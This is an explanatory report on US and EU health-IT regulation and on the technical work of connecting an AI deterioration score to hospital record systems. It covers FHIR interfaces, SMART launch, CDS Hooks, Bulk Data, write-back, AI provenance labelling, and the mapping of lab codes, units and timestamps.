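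The ban also covers far more data than the certified interface. Since October 2022 it has applied to essentially all electronic information about patients that organisations use to make decisions about them. Suppose Hospital B wants its ventilator settings for another AI tool. US Core has no profile for them, so the vendor does not have to supply them through the certified interface. But if the record system holds them, the vendor still needs a good reason to refuse access to them by any route.

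The exceptions define the good reasons, which include privacy, security, preventing harm and *infeasibility*, which covers some requests that a vendor cannot reasonably meet. Other exceptions govern fees and licences. In December 2025 ONC published answers to common questions about the exceptions, and Alston & Bird summarise several that bear on AI tools. A vendor that demands a share of a tool's revenue in return for access will generally not meet the fees exception. A vendor must also think carefully before it delays or restricts automated access. The deterioration score can only use automated access, because it needs four values for every patient every hour, which is too many for people to look up by hand.

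#### Penalties and enforcement so far

Penalties for information blocking differ by type of organisation. Developers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and developers can also lose their certification. *Grants, Contracts, and Other Agreements* (2023), from the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, put these fines into regulation, and they apply to conduct from September 2023. A hospital that blocks information loses its standing in Medicare's programme and part of its payment increase. Reynolds (2026), in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*, points out that clinicians often block information out of old habits, such as holding back laboratory results until a doctor has signed them off.

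Enforcement has been slow. Reynolds reports that ONC had logged 2,450 possible claims between April 2021, when the rules took effect, and October 2026. The total does not show how many of these complaints were justified. HHS declared enforcement a priority in September 2025, and on 11 February 2026 ONC announced that it had begun sending letters of nonconformity to some record-system developers, partly over the performance of their interfaces. *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman and Franco, 2026) describes investigations as under way that month.

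Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said at a 2026 industry conference that a developer that receives a notice can reply that it is following the rules, according to Healthcare Dive. If ONC disagrees, it works with the developer on a corrective plan and withdraws certification only if the developer fails to carry it out. The article calls the notices the first potential enforcement action in the nearly ten years since Congress passed the ban. Keane also said that the law does not define what counts as a single instance of blocking, so "in theory, the penalties could be quite large".

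The threat of lost certification is harder to use against a large vendor than a small one. Certification protects the Medicare payments of the vendor's customers, so withdrawing it from a company that serves hundreds of hospitals would also penalize those hospitals. Fines penalize only the vendor, and may turn out to matter more.

There are some signs that information blocking is declining. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports a drop in the number of these exchanges, which pass records between organisations, that encounter it by their own account. ONC added that some companies may still block information often. This is only indirect evidence about AI tools, because a hospital's request to connect a vendor's competitor raises commercial questions that passing a record to another hospital does not.

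### The HTI-5 rule of October 2026

In December 2025 ONC proposed to cut the certification programme by more than half. HHS estimated that the proposal would save developers over 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026 and is much more modest, as Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reports. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* sets out the proposal, and Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, gives the final numbers:

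| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed, out of 60 | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left alone | 19 | 39 |
| FHIR interface criterion | Kept | Kept |
| Information-blocking exceptions | Narrowed | Decision deferred |

ONC expects the final rule to save $1.5 billion. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

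HTI-5 has little immediate effect on a tool that reads data through the certified interface, because its cuts are largely to older functions and to criteria that do not use FHIR. The proposal had also kept three newer FHIR criteria for prior authorisation, which means asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, describes the cuts as making way for future requirements based on FHIR. ONC wants those requirements to improve automation and performance, cover more data and "move beyond read-only interactions". It also hopes that developers will combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to other software. But the text also says that FHIR needs more work for some uses. This part of the rule states ONC's intentions and doesn't require vendors to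 accept writes from outside AI tools.

#### The changes that ONC deferred

The deferred changes to information blocking might have done more for AI tools than the new certification criteria. Two of the changes concern when a vendor may refuse a request. *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*, a note on the proposal by the law firm McDermott, concluded that the changes and ONC's guidance together would leave fewer circumstances in which a vendor could refuse.

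One change was to the *manner* exception, which covers how a vendor supplies data when it and the requester cannot agree on the method or terms. In its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC worried that some organisations were citing this exception for agreements "to which it has never applied". A small developer may well believe a letter from a vendor's lawyers that wrongly cites the exception.

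The other change concerned writing to the record. Under HTI-1, the infeasibility exception includes a condition that lets a vendor refuse some third-party requests to modify data. ONC proposed removing this condition, but it remains for now. The condition does not apply when a hospital itself asks a vendor that handles patient data on its behalf. If Hospital B wants the deterioration score in the record, it should therefore ask its vendor directly rather than leave the request to the score's developers. The vendor may still have other grounds for refusing, such as security.

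#### Reactions to the rule

Vendors welcomed the cuts and the delay. The EHR Association (2026), their trade body, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. It also thanked the agency for taking its concerns about information blocking seriously and for allowing more time to consider them.

Critics have focused on a different part of the rule. Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) objects that ONC has stopped requiring vendors to explain their predictive AI tools to the hospitals that use them. The change affects how hospitals evaluate a model more than how they connect it to their record systems.

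### The dispute over vendors' motives

Vendors say they support open exchange, and they can point to Argonaut, which they joined before any rule required FHIR. Critics reply that vendors provide the interface required for certification but keep fuller access in proprietary interfaces, on terms they control. Congress had a similar complaint in 2016. Alston & Bird list proprietary APIs, contractual restrictions, excessive fees and strategic delays among the practices that led to the ban on information blocking.

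Vendors disagreed about the 2020 rule before it was issued, so their positions then don't settle why most of them support FHIR. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, urged hospital leaders to oppose the draft, and the company argued that it would put patients' privacy at risk once data reached outside apps. Cerner, then Epic's main rival, supported the rule. Epic's concern about privacy may have been sincere, but as the vendor with the most hospital customers, it also had the most to lose from an interface that made record systems easier to bypass.

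In December 2025, the attorney general of Texas sued Epic, alleging that it monopolises the market for record systems and restricts parents' access to their children's data (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). Epic rejects the case, saying that the state misunderstands its business and that doctors and health systems decide what parents can see. If Epic is right about the last point, some restrictions that seem to come from the vendor are settings the hospital chose, so Hospital B should check its own settings before blaming its vendor.

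In the other case, filed in January 2026, Epic sued Health Gorilla, a health information network, and several companies that had obtained records through such exchange, alleging that they had misused patients' data. Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has admitted sharing records improperly. Epic accused another, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. SelfRx says it does not know who took them, and Epic has dropped its claims against the company (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*).

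This second case concerns exchange between organisations, not a hospital's own FHIR interface, but it still supports the vendors' argument that somebody has to check who is asking for records and why. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a tool that a hospital has chosen, reviewed and contracted for, because the hospital has already done that checking.

Both accounts of the vendors' motives are probably right, but about different kinds of access. Vendors have been willing to let outside tools read common data, and some did so early. Their interests diverge from a hospital's when an outside tool needs unusual data, faster access or a place on the clinician's screen. A fair test of a vendor is whether an outside tool can get the same access as the vendor's own tool, on published terms.

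### Europe and the rest of the world

The European Union is introducing similar requirements some years after the US. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force on 26 March 2025 and applies to record systems sold in the EU. Each system must include a component that can exchange data in a common European format. Manufacturers will have to assess their products against the requirements and put a CE mark on them. The regulation also forbids features that unduly restrict authorised access to the data. This resembles the US ban on information blocking but applies to the product's design.

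The main dates are:

- **March 2027:** the European Commission's deadline for the main technical rules, including the exchange format.
- **March 2029:** patient summaries and electronic prescriptions must be exchangeable across the EU. Most of the rules on reusing health data for research and for developing AI also start to apply.
- **March 2031:** laboratory results, medical images and hospital discharge reports follow.

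The regulation does not name FHIR. The Commission's technical rules will set the format, and they will probably be based on FHIR because of HL7 Europe's work on FHIR guides. Until then, a hospital in Europe depends more on national rules and on its contract than a US hospital does. A developer who wants creatinine results from European hospitals may have to wait until 2031 for a requirement that covers all those hospitals.

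The evidence is thinner outside the United States. The 2026 State of FHIR survey gathered answers from 101 experts in 63 countries, fewer than two per country on average. These experts are well placed to know whether their government has adopted FHIR as policy, but less likely to know how many hospitals have a working interface. Because they work with FHIR, they may also notice its successes more than its absence. The survey therefore cannot be used to estimate a figure comparable to the 93% for US hospitals.

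### What a hospital can count on, and what it must ask for

A US hospital with a certified record system can count on having a FHIR R4 interface for reading common data, and the law bars its vendor from unreasonably obstructing access. The table shows what this means for the deterioration score and similar tools.

| What the tool needs | Does certification require it? | What to ask the vendor |
|---|---|---|
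| Age, heart rate, creatinine and lactate | Yes, for data in the record system | How soon does a new result appear in the interface? |
| Many patients' records for testing | Yes, through Bulk Data | How large can an export be, and how long does it take? |
| Doses that nurses gave, or ventilator settings | No, US Core 6.1.0 has no profile for either | Which other interface has them, and at what price? |
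| Hourly queries for every ward patient | The queries yes, a set speed no | How many requests does the server allow, and how fast does it answer? |
| Writing the score into the record | No | Which fields can an outside tool write to, and who approves it? |
| Alerting a nurse inside the record system | No | Can an outside tool trigger an alert, or only the vendor's own? |

Hospital B should also ask which version of US Core its server supports. Certification requires only version 6.1.0, and a tool built for a newer version may need fields, such as reference ranges, that a certified server does not provide.

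The 93% figure needs the same caution because it counts hospitals that have a certified interface, not those that have connected an outside AI tool to it. A hospital with the interface may still need its vendor's help, or its own staff's time, before the first query works.

The best time to ask for anything beyond the certified minimum is before signing or renewing a contract, when the vendor could still lose the sale. Hospital B should ask for the answers in writing, with prices and response times. If the vendor refuses access and gives its reason in writing, the hospital's lawyers can compare that reason with the exceptions, and ONC can examine it if the hospital files a claim.

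## Connecting an AI tool to the record system

Hospital B's FHIR server can supply the four inputs that the deterioration score needs, but something has to trigger each run, such as a clinician opening an app, a timer, a new laboratory result or an order. The choice of trigger affects how soon a nurse learns that a patient is getting worse and how much of the connection the developers must rebuild at the next hospital.

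### An app that a clinician opens

SMART on FHIR, the rules for launching and authorising outside applications, suits tools that people use to look up one patient, such as a graph of a risk score over the past week or a chat window for questions about the record.

Before the first launch, the developers register the app with the hospital's authorisation server and receive an identifier for it. HL7's *SMART App Launch* does not standardise registration, so the process can differ from one record system to the next. The launch itself is standard. Suppose a doctor at Hospital B has patient 8213's chart open and clicks on the app:

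1. The record system opens the app's web address and adds two values: the address of the FHIR server and a code for this particular launch.
2. The app downloads a settings file from a fixed location on the server. The file lists the addresses for requesting authorisation and tokens.
3. The app sends the browser to the authorisation address with its identifier, the launch code and a list of *scopes*, which are the permissions it wants. Here it requests patient/Patient.r, to read the patient's details, and patient/Observation.rs, to read and search the patient's observations.
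4. The authorisation server applies the hospital's rules and may ask the doctor to approve. If it grants access, it sends the browser back to the app with a code that usually expires within about a minute.
5. The app exchanges this code for an *access token*, a string that works as a temporary pass. The reply also contains the patient's id and the scopes that the server granted.
6. The app sends its query, `GET [base]/Observation?patient=8213&code=2160-0`, with the token attached. The server checks that the token is still valid and covers Observations, then returns the creatinine results.

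HL7 recommends that an access token last no more than an hour. An app that needs access for longer can request a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens.

The server may grant fewer scopes than the app requested. If Hospital B allows access to the Patient resource but not to Observations, the launch will succeed but every search for creatinine will fail. The app should check the granted scopes and show an error if any are missing, because a score calculated without creatinine could look normal.

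A more dangerous failure occurs when the doctor switches to another patient's chart without closing the app. SMART has no step that updates the app, so the doctor could read patient 8213's score beside somebody else's results. A companion standard called FHIRcast keeps apps on the same patient. An app that doesn't use it should at least display the patient's name prominently.

A SMART app also does nothing for a patient whose chart nobody opens, so it cannot be the main route for the deterioration score, which is meant to find patients whose decline the staff have missed.

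### A background service with its own credentials

The score runs every hour without a clinician to log in. For programs like this, SMART has a second method, Backend Services, in which the program identifies itself with its own credentials. According to HL7, a server that supports Backend Services lists "client_credentials" among the grant types in the settings file from step 2, so Hospital B's programmers can check for it there.

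The developers can't reuse Hospital A's connection details, because each hospital's FHIR server publishes the addresses of its own authorisation server, as Oracle's *Authorization Framework* explains. The *Framework* also says that developers can replace a leaked secret. A leak is more serious here than with a SMART app, because the credentials may give access to the records of every patient on the wards.

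A background service can also fail without anyone noticing. If its credentials expire at 2 am on a Sunday, the scores stop, and to the nurses this looks like a quiet night. The display should show when each score was last calculated, and a missed run should alert the hospital's IT staff.

### A call from the record system: CDS Hooks

With CDS Hooks, the record system calls an outside service at set points, known as hooks, in a clinician's work. This method suits advice about what the clinician is doing at that moment.

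Patient 8213 has a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL, and a doctor is about to sign an order for ibuprofen, which can further damage failing kidneys. Hospital B has connected a prescribing service to the order-sign hook. The table shows what the record system and the service send each other, using the fields in HL7's *CDS Hooks* and the context that HL7's *CDS Hooks Library* defines for this hook.

| Part of the call | Content in this example |
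|---|---|
| Trigger | order-sign, with a unique identifier for this call |
| Context | Ids of the doctor, the patient and the hospital stay, and the unsigned ibuprofen order |
| Prefetched data | Patient 8213's details and latest creatinine result |
| Access to more data | The FHIR server's address and a short-lived token |
| Returned card | "Creatinine 1.8 mg/dL: avoid ibuprofen", marked as a warning, with its source |
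| Suggestion on the card | Delete the ibuprofen order and create one for paracetamol |

The *prefetched* data save time. The service publishes in advance a list of searches for the data it always needs, and the record system fills in the patient's id, runs the searches and sends the results with the call. The record system may skip any of these searches, in which case the service has to fetch the missing data itself with the token. If it can't, it must return an error.

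The doctor can accept the suggestion, dismiss the card or ignore it. The record system can report acceptances and dismissals to the service but does not report ignored cards. An acceptance rate calculated from this feedback alone will therefore be too high.

CDS Hooks doesn't require record systems to support any particular hook, so a service can be hard to move from one system to another. athenahealth's *athenaOne CDS Hooks Integration Guide* lists only order-select, which fires when a clinician selects an order. The prescribing service, built for order-sign, would need changes to run on athenaOne.

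The current version of the CDS Hooks standard is 2.0.1. According to HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (24 November 2026), version 3.0.0 was still in preparation. It is largely normative, so services built on its stable parts should need fewer changes later.

### When the outside service is slow or down

HL7 wants CDS Hooks services to respond in about half a second, because the doctor may be unable to finish signing until they do. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to checking insurance coverage allows more time. Services must respond within 5 seconds for most calls and 10 for some, at least 90% of the time. If a reply is late, the record system may abandon the call or handle the reply when it arrives, but it must let the clinician carry on without waiting.

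At 2,000 calls a day, a service could meet that target and still respond late 200 times. The limits apply only to coverage checks, so Hospital B needs to agree separate limits for a prescribing service.

The service can reply faster at signing if the record system also calls it when the doctor selects ibuprofen, because it can fetch the creatinine in advance. However, the laboratory may release a new result before the doctor signs. HL7 lists advice based on outdated patient data among the safety risks of CDS Hooks.

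The worst failure is probably one that goes unnoticed. A working service returns an empty list of cards when it has no advice, while a service that is down returns nothing. Unless the record system displays a notice that the service is unavailable, the doctor sees the same screen in both cases and may assume from the lack of a warning that ibuprofen is safe. In the coverage guide, HL7 allows this notice but doesn't require it. The hospital should insist on the notice for any check that doctors come to rely on.

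### Bulk Data for testing

A program requests a Bulk Data export of many patients' records, and the server prepares the files in the background. The program checks the job's progress until the server returns a list of files to download. ASTP/ONC's *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), a set of conference slides, counts more than 269 certified implementations, including those of Epic, Cerner and MEDITECH.

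This is the natural way for Hospital B to collect data on a year of past patients for testing the score. It works badly for live scores because the server may not have the files ready when a score is needed. The slides also call for better performance and wider support for useful options, such as exporting only what has changed since a given date. Without that option, each export repeats everything in the previous one.

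### Subscriptions for changes

With Subscriptions, a program registers for a topic, such as new laboratory results, instead of *polling* (sending the same query repeatedly).

Subscriptions would suit the deterioration score well, but hospitals may not have them yet. HL7 has published a version of the R5 design for R4 servers, and US Core has since added the Patient Data Feed, a single broad topic meant to be easy for vendors to adopt. In February 2026, ASTP/ONC described Subscriptions in its slides as "starting to be available in production".

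If a fault stops the notices, the program may run as if nothing has changed. Polling the record system in the background, perhaps every few hours, would catch any missed changes.

### Version 2 feeds and vendors' own interfaces

Hospitals have had a kind of event notice for decades, the HL7 version 2 message. When the laboratory releases a creatinine result, its software sends one of these messages to the record system, and the hospital can route a copy to the score. The message arrives within seconds and puts no load on the FHIR server. But each message contains only the latest event, so the score's developers must store earlier values and apply corrections themselves. They must also adapt to how each hospital fills in the optional fields.

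Vendors' proprietary interfaces can provide access to data and functions that the standard ones don't, such as ventilator settings or a place on the nurse's screen. But code written for one vendor's interface won't work with another's. Epic's developer documentation covers FHIR, CDS Hooks, Bulk Data and version 2 interfaces, and a single tool may well use several of them.

*DEPLOYR*, a Stanford framework for running researchers' models in the live record system, shows how such a mixture works. Its developers tested it by silently running 12 models, each triggered when a clinician clicked a button. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* then used DEPLOYR to run a model that predicts genetic test results. When a clinician placed an order, a hidden Epic alert started a script in Microsoft's cloud. The script fetched the patient's diagnoses, drugs and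 earlier results through Epic's FHIR-based interfaces and saved the prediction in a separate database.

At a hospital with another vendor's record system, the developers might be able to reuse much of the code for fetching data. They would have to find a new trigger, though, because the hidden alert is an Epic feature.

### Three triggers for the deterioration score

Suppose Hospital B has 400 ward patients. Each day, each patient has six new heart rate readings, one creatinine result and one lactate result, and doctors sign orders for the patient five times.

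| Trigger | Load per day | Average wait from new value to new score |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly polling | 400 × 3 searches × 24 = 28,800 searches | 30 minutes |
| Event notices | 400 × 8 = 3,200 notices, and up to 3,200 searches | Under a minute, if the server is prompt |
| Call at order signing | 400 × 5 = 2,000 calls | 2.4 hours |

With hourly polling, at most one search in nine finds anything new, and the tool doesn't pick up a creatinine result that the laboratory released at 7.02 until the 8 o'clock run, 58 minutes later. A server that accepts several codes in one search would cut the number of searches to 9,600.

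The call at order signing puts the least load on the system but is the wrong trigger for this tool. The 2.4-hour average wait is based on doctors signing orders at even intervals. In practice, orders bunch around ward rounds, which makes the average wait longer, and a patient who deteriorates at 3 am may have no new orders until somebody notices.

Event notices are the best choice here if the server offers them, and a version 2 feed is a good substitute. But if a patient's creatinine and lactate arrive a few seconds apart, the first notice can trigger a score that combines the new creatinine with yesterday's lactate. The program should wait a minute or so for the rest of the results.

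Hourly polling is still a reasonable way to start because it matches how Hospital A runs the model and needs only searches that a certified server already supports.

### How hospitals connected outside software in 2024

The best evidence on which connections hospitals use comes from the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, reported in ASTP/ONC's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026). In the survey, 91% of hospitals brought clinical data from third-party technology into the record system, but only 52% did so through a standards-based API. For sending clinical data out, the figures were 83% and 39%. The other methods were mainly vendors' proprietary APIs and HL7 interfaces.

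| Hospitals | Data in, any method | Data in, standards-based | Data out, any method | Data out, standards-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91% | 52% | 83% | 39% |
| Epic, Cerner or MEDITECH | 94% | 56% | 87% | 43% |
| Other vendors | 67% | 20% | 55% | 15% |
| Part of a hospital system | 97% | 60% | 90% | 47% |
| Independent | 77% | 33% | 67% | 21% |

The figures are lower still for decision support alone, the use closest to the deterioration score. ASTP/ONC's slides show that 75% of hospitals brought data in for this purpose, and 35% did so through a standards-based API. 63% sent data out, and 24% did so through a standards-based API.

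Sending data out matters most to the score, which can't run without its inputs. A developer who promises that a tool will connect to any hospital with FHIR is relying on an interface that 93% of hospitals had that year, but that only a minority used to send data to outside clinical tools. At a hospital with a smaller vendor, the score could easily be the first outside clinical tool to receive data this way.

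The survey doesn't show that the standard interfaces would have failed, because many hospitals already had working version 2 connections and little reason to replace them. The questions also covered monitoring devices and telehealth, not just software like the score. But the 52% and 39% are generous measures of standardisation, since a hospital counted if it used a standards-based API for just one clinical purpose. Hospitals answered between April and September 2024, so current use may be higher.

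Anyone planning to move an AI tool to another record system can reasonably assume that the FHIR queries will carry over but that some other part of the connection won't. Adapting that part will probably cost the most at independent hospitals, which may also have the fewest programmers to do it.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A tool that only reads the record can still give bad advice, but it leaves the record unchanged. *Write-back*, in which an outside tool adds or changes data, affects everyone who uses the record afterwards. A wrong allergy entry can block a drug the patient needs, and a wrong lactate value can change another model's output. Before a record-system vendor accepts entries from outside tools, it has to decide who is responsible for them, which checks they must pass and what happens when two people edit the same item. US certification requires only read access, so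 each vendor makes these decisions in its own way.

Updates can also delete data by accident. In a CDS Hooks suggestion, an update must contain the entire new version of the resource, as in an ordinary FHIR update. If a tool reads an order, keeps only the fields it supports and sends the order back with a new dose, it can delete the other fields, possibly including the instruction not to give the drug.

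Vendors reduce these risks by limiting what a tool can write, and often by requiring a clinician to approve the change. According to athenahealth's guide, a suggestion can create or delete an order. Under the CDS Hooks standard, such a suggestion takes effect only if the clinician selects it. The standard also includes *system actions*, which are changes that a service proposes without showing them to anyone. The record system decides whether to apply them.

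ASTP/ONC's *Checking In on Hospital EHR APIs* reports that in 2022 about four in five hospitals used APIs that let clinicians' apps write to the record system as well as read from it. A developer also needs to know what an app is allowed to write, because a hospital that lets it file a blood pressure reading may not let it place an order.

The deterioration score requires little of the record system, which only has to store a number. *FHIR-Former*, a framework for training language models on FHIR data, stores its predictions as RiskAssessment resources, which FHIR provides for this purpose. If Hospital B's server doesn't accept them, the score could be stored as an Observation. In either case, the developers should check where the number appears, because a nurse may never open the screen that shows it.

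### Marking what AI wrote

People who read a score or a drafted note in the record need to know that AI produced it. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development in late 2026, provides a label and a more detailed record to show this.

The label is the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which goes in the security field at the top of a resource. Any program can find it there without a second query. The guide requires it on every resource that AI has influenced, even if AI supplied only one field. It also provides a way to mark individual fields, so a laboratory report, for example, can show that AI chose only the diagnosis code.

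The label does not show how much of the content came from AI or whether a clinician reviewed it, so a note that a doctor rewrote has the same label as one that nobody read.

A *Provenance* resource records how another resource came about. For a deterioration score, it can include the model and its version, the input data such as creatinine, the time of the run, and anyone who checked the result. It can also link to a model card, which describes how the developers trained the model, and for a language model it can include the prompt.

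Suppose Hospital B discovers that version 1.4 of the score halved every probability. If each score has a Provenance resource, staff can search for that version to find the affected patients. With only the label, they would have to sort through the output of every AI tool in the hospital.

But provenance is optional in the guide, so its absence doesn't mean that a person wrote the entry. Hospitals have also tended to record provenance in their own ways. In *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* (2025), Vreeman, HL7's chief AI officer, recalls that nearly everyone agreed it was needed but had little reason to standardise it before AI. Vreeman compares using AI at scale without such records to building aircraft without flight recorders.

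Two German practices with about ten doctors use the guide, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). Software there transcribes the doctor's speech and removes identifying details, and a language model turns the text into proposed FHIR resources. The doctor approves them before the system saves them with Provenance. In August the developer, Malte Sussdorff, was also adding the label, so that an "AI assisted" tag would appear beside each affected field. Clicking the tag would open the full history.

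The guide does not yet explain how to record a chain of models like this one, in which speech software transcribes what the doctor says and a language model processes the transcript. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance. If the wrong drug turns up in the record, they can then check whether the error was already in the transcript or the language model introduced it.

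## Mapping one hospital's data to what the tool expects

*Mapping* translates a hospital's local codes, units and fields into those the tool expects. Once the deterioration score is connected to Hospital B's server, its queries return well-formed data, but somebody still has to find out whether the value labelled creatinine means the same thing as it did at Hospital A.

FHIR leaves some choices open, so two conforming servers can send different data for the same clinical fact. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), they can differ in the resource type, the field or the coding convention. One hospital might record kidney failure as a Condition with a SNOMED CT code, and another as a billing diagnosis. At a third, the only evidence might be a high creatinine result and a sentence in a doctor's note. A tool that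 searches for the SNOMED CT code would find only the patient at the first hospital.

### Missing, wrong and competing codes

LOINC has more than 104,000 codes, but it was developed largely separately from commercial laboratory systems, so each laboratory has to map its own test names to LOINC codes, as *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* explains. A search by LOINC code misses any results that a laboratory has not coded, without indicating that they exist.

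Common tests are the most likely to have codes. Marsolo, Curtis and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* that 100 to 150 tests can make up 85% of laboratory volume in an average health system, with hundreds or thousands of rarer tests making up the rest. Creatinine and lactate probably have codes at most hospitals. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* found that mapping of microbiology tests at 53 Taiwanese hospitals was about 82% complete, whether the hospital's own staff or a contractor had done it.

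A wrong code is more dangerous than a missing one. Marsolo and colleagues compared the original names of the 200 most frequent laboratory tests and drugs at Mayo Clinic, Duke and the University of Florida with their assigned codes. One site had coded about 266,000 chloride results, from about 50,000 patients, as creatinine. Another had coded direct bilirubin, a liver test, as a count of immune cells. Each error affected less than 1% of the records, and some may have arisen when staff copied the data into the research database the team examined.

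A chloride result labeled with the code for creatinine passes every format check, because the code is real and comes from the right list. Marsolo and colleagues conclude that nobody can confirm a code without looking at the source data. Hospital B should therefore send its local test name along with the LOINC code.

Laboratories also choose different codes for the same test. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes used at five US medical centres with those the tests' manufacturers recommend. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%), but one centre accounted for 108 of the mismatches. At the other four, they differed for 28 of 132 tests (21%). A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, but it is enough to make a search for one code miss the result.

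Besides 2160-0, creatinine has separate codes for results in moles (14682-9) and for whole blood (38483-4). Lactate has different codes for arterial and venous blood. The score's developers need a list of acceptable codes for each input, and a clinician has to decide whether the model can treat those codes as equivalent.

A single code sometimes covers results that a tool should keep apart. All three sites that Marsolo and colleagues studied used the same code for glucose readings from bedside meters and results from the laboratory.

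### Units

Suppose a Canadian hospital, Hospital C, also adopts the score. Its laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. A near-normal result of 1.2 mg/dL at Hospital A would be 106 µmol/L at Hospital C. The server sends the number, the unit and the right LOINC code, but the score's pipeline copies only the number into a column called "creatinine".

The model now receives a creatinine value of 106 mg/dL, far above what doctors see even in patients on dialysis. If the model adds 0.4 to its sum for each mg/dL, creatinine contributes about 42 instead of 0.48, and the predicted risk is practically 100%. The table uses invented medians for the two hospitals to show which checks would catch the mistake.

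| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FHIR validation of the Observation | Valid code, number and unit | Pass |
| Format of the pipeline's table | The column is full and contains only numbers | Pass |
| Plausible range, 0.2 to 20 mg/dL | 106 is too high | Fail |
| Distribution | Median 0.9 at Hospital A, 80 at Hospital C | Fail |

The distribution check also points to the cause, because Hospital C's median is about 88 times Hospital A's.

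Nurses at Hospital C would notice this error within an hour, since nearly every patient would trigger an alert. The reverse error is harder to notice. If a model trained on µmol/L received mg/dL, it would treat a 4.0 from a patient with failing kidneys as almost no creatinine, and the nurse would get no alert.

Range checks work less well for lactate. A normal 1.5 mmol/L is about 13.5 mg/dL, and if that number is mislabeled as 13.5 mmol/L, it is still possible in a patient with severe shock. Each value looks plausible alone, so the error shows only in the distribution, because a whole ward can't be in shock. But if 3% of a hospital's results come from an outside laboratory with different units, the overall median will hardly move. Comparing distributions laboratory by laboratory is safer.

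In *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) measured how common unit problems are in 6.34 billion laboratory results that the data company ConcertAI holds on US cancer patients. Only 73.1% had the preferred unit for their LOINC code, though some of the rest had a harmless synonym for it. About 7% had no unit.

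Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson then corrected the data automatically. When a unit doesn't fit the test's code, their program changes the code or converts the value, but only if the result falls within a plausible range. If a value in g/dL might be a mistyped mg/dL, the program chooses the unit that puts the value closer to the test's usual median. The share of values with the preferred unit rose to 99.7%. This figure measures agreement with their own table of units, which they built from the same data, not with what the laboratories originally measured.

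The miscoded chloride shows how automatic correction could go wrong. A normal chloride is around 104 mmol/L. If a pipeline receives that value labelled as creatinine and without its unit, it looks like a creatinine of 104 µmol/L. Dividing by 88.4 gives 1.2 mg/dL, a believable result even though nobody has measured the patient's creatinine. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson intend their method for research, not bedside decisions. A score used in live care should exclude any result with a missing or unexpected unit until somebody has found the reason.

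Conversion tables need checking too. One simplified example in the same paper gives blood glucose the LOINC code for platelets, and another converts g/L to mg/dL by multiplying by 1 instead of 100.

### Times

A laboratory result should include both when the sample was taken and when the result was released, but hospitals don't always fill in these fields the same way. If the two times are identical for every creatinine result at Hospital B, its laboratory software is probably copying one into the other.

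The difference between sampling time and release time matters when results arrive out of order. Suppose a nurse takes blood for a lactate test at 6.10, but the laboratory doesn't release the result until 9.00. A second sample, taken at 8.00, goes through an analyser on the ward and has a result by 8.02. If Hospital B's sampling times are really release times, the score will treat the older lactate as the latest. Heart rates have a similar problem when a nurse writes down the 6.00 reading at 8.00.

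Dates are even less reliable for documents. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) compared the recorded dates of about 1.2 million documents with the clinical dates in their text. The documents came from 10,000 patients at University Medicine Essen in Germany, whose FHIR server holds nearly 2 billion resources. At most 58.8% of the dates matched to the day, and 36.5% were more than a day apart. Of the documents linked to a hospital visit, 56.5% had dates outside that visit. A language model that summarises a patient's history in order of recorded date could put a complication before the operation that caused it.

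### Data that the interface does not return

Nurses chart much of their work in flowsheets, grids whose rows each hospital defines. A certified interface returns the standard vital signs from these flowsheets but may omit rows such as the patient's oxygen device or level of consciousness. *Measuring the Coverage of the HL7® FHIR® Standard in Supporting Data Acquisition* found that FHIR could represent 71% to 92% of the data elements for three public health registries. These are best-case figures, since the researchers worked from the specifications and didn't test a hospital's server.

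Converting data from a more detailed model can also lose information. *FHIRconnect* (2025) counts eight fields in openEHR's model of a procedure that have no equivalent in FHIR's basic Procedure resource. Their contents are lost unless a profile adds extensions to hold them.

Hospital coders usually assign billing codes after discharge, so some diagnoses appear in the record only after the patient has gone home. At one site in Marsolo and colleagues' study, 1,868 patients with chronic kidney disease had metabolic acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood) recorded in 2021. Billing data contained the diagnosis for 99% of them, but clinicians had entered it for only 3%. If a model is trained on billing codes, most of these diagnoses will be missing when it runs on current patients.

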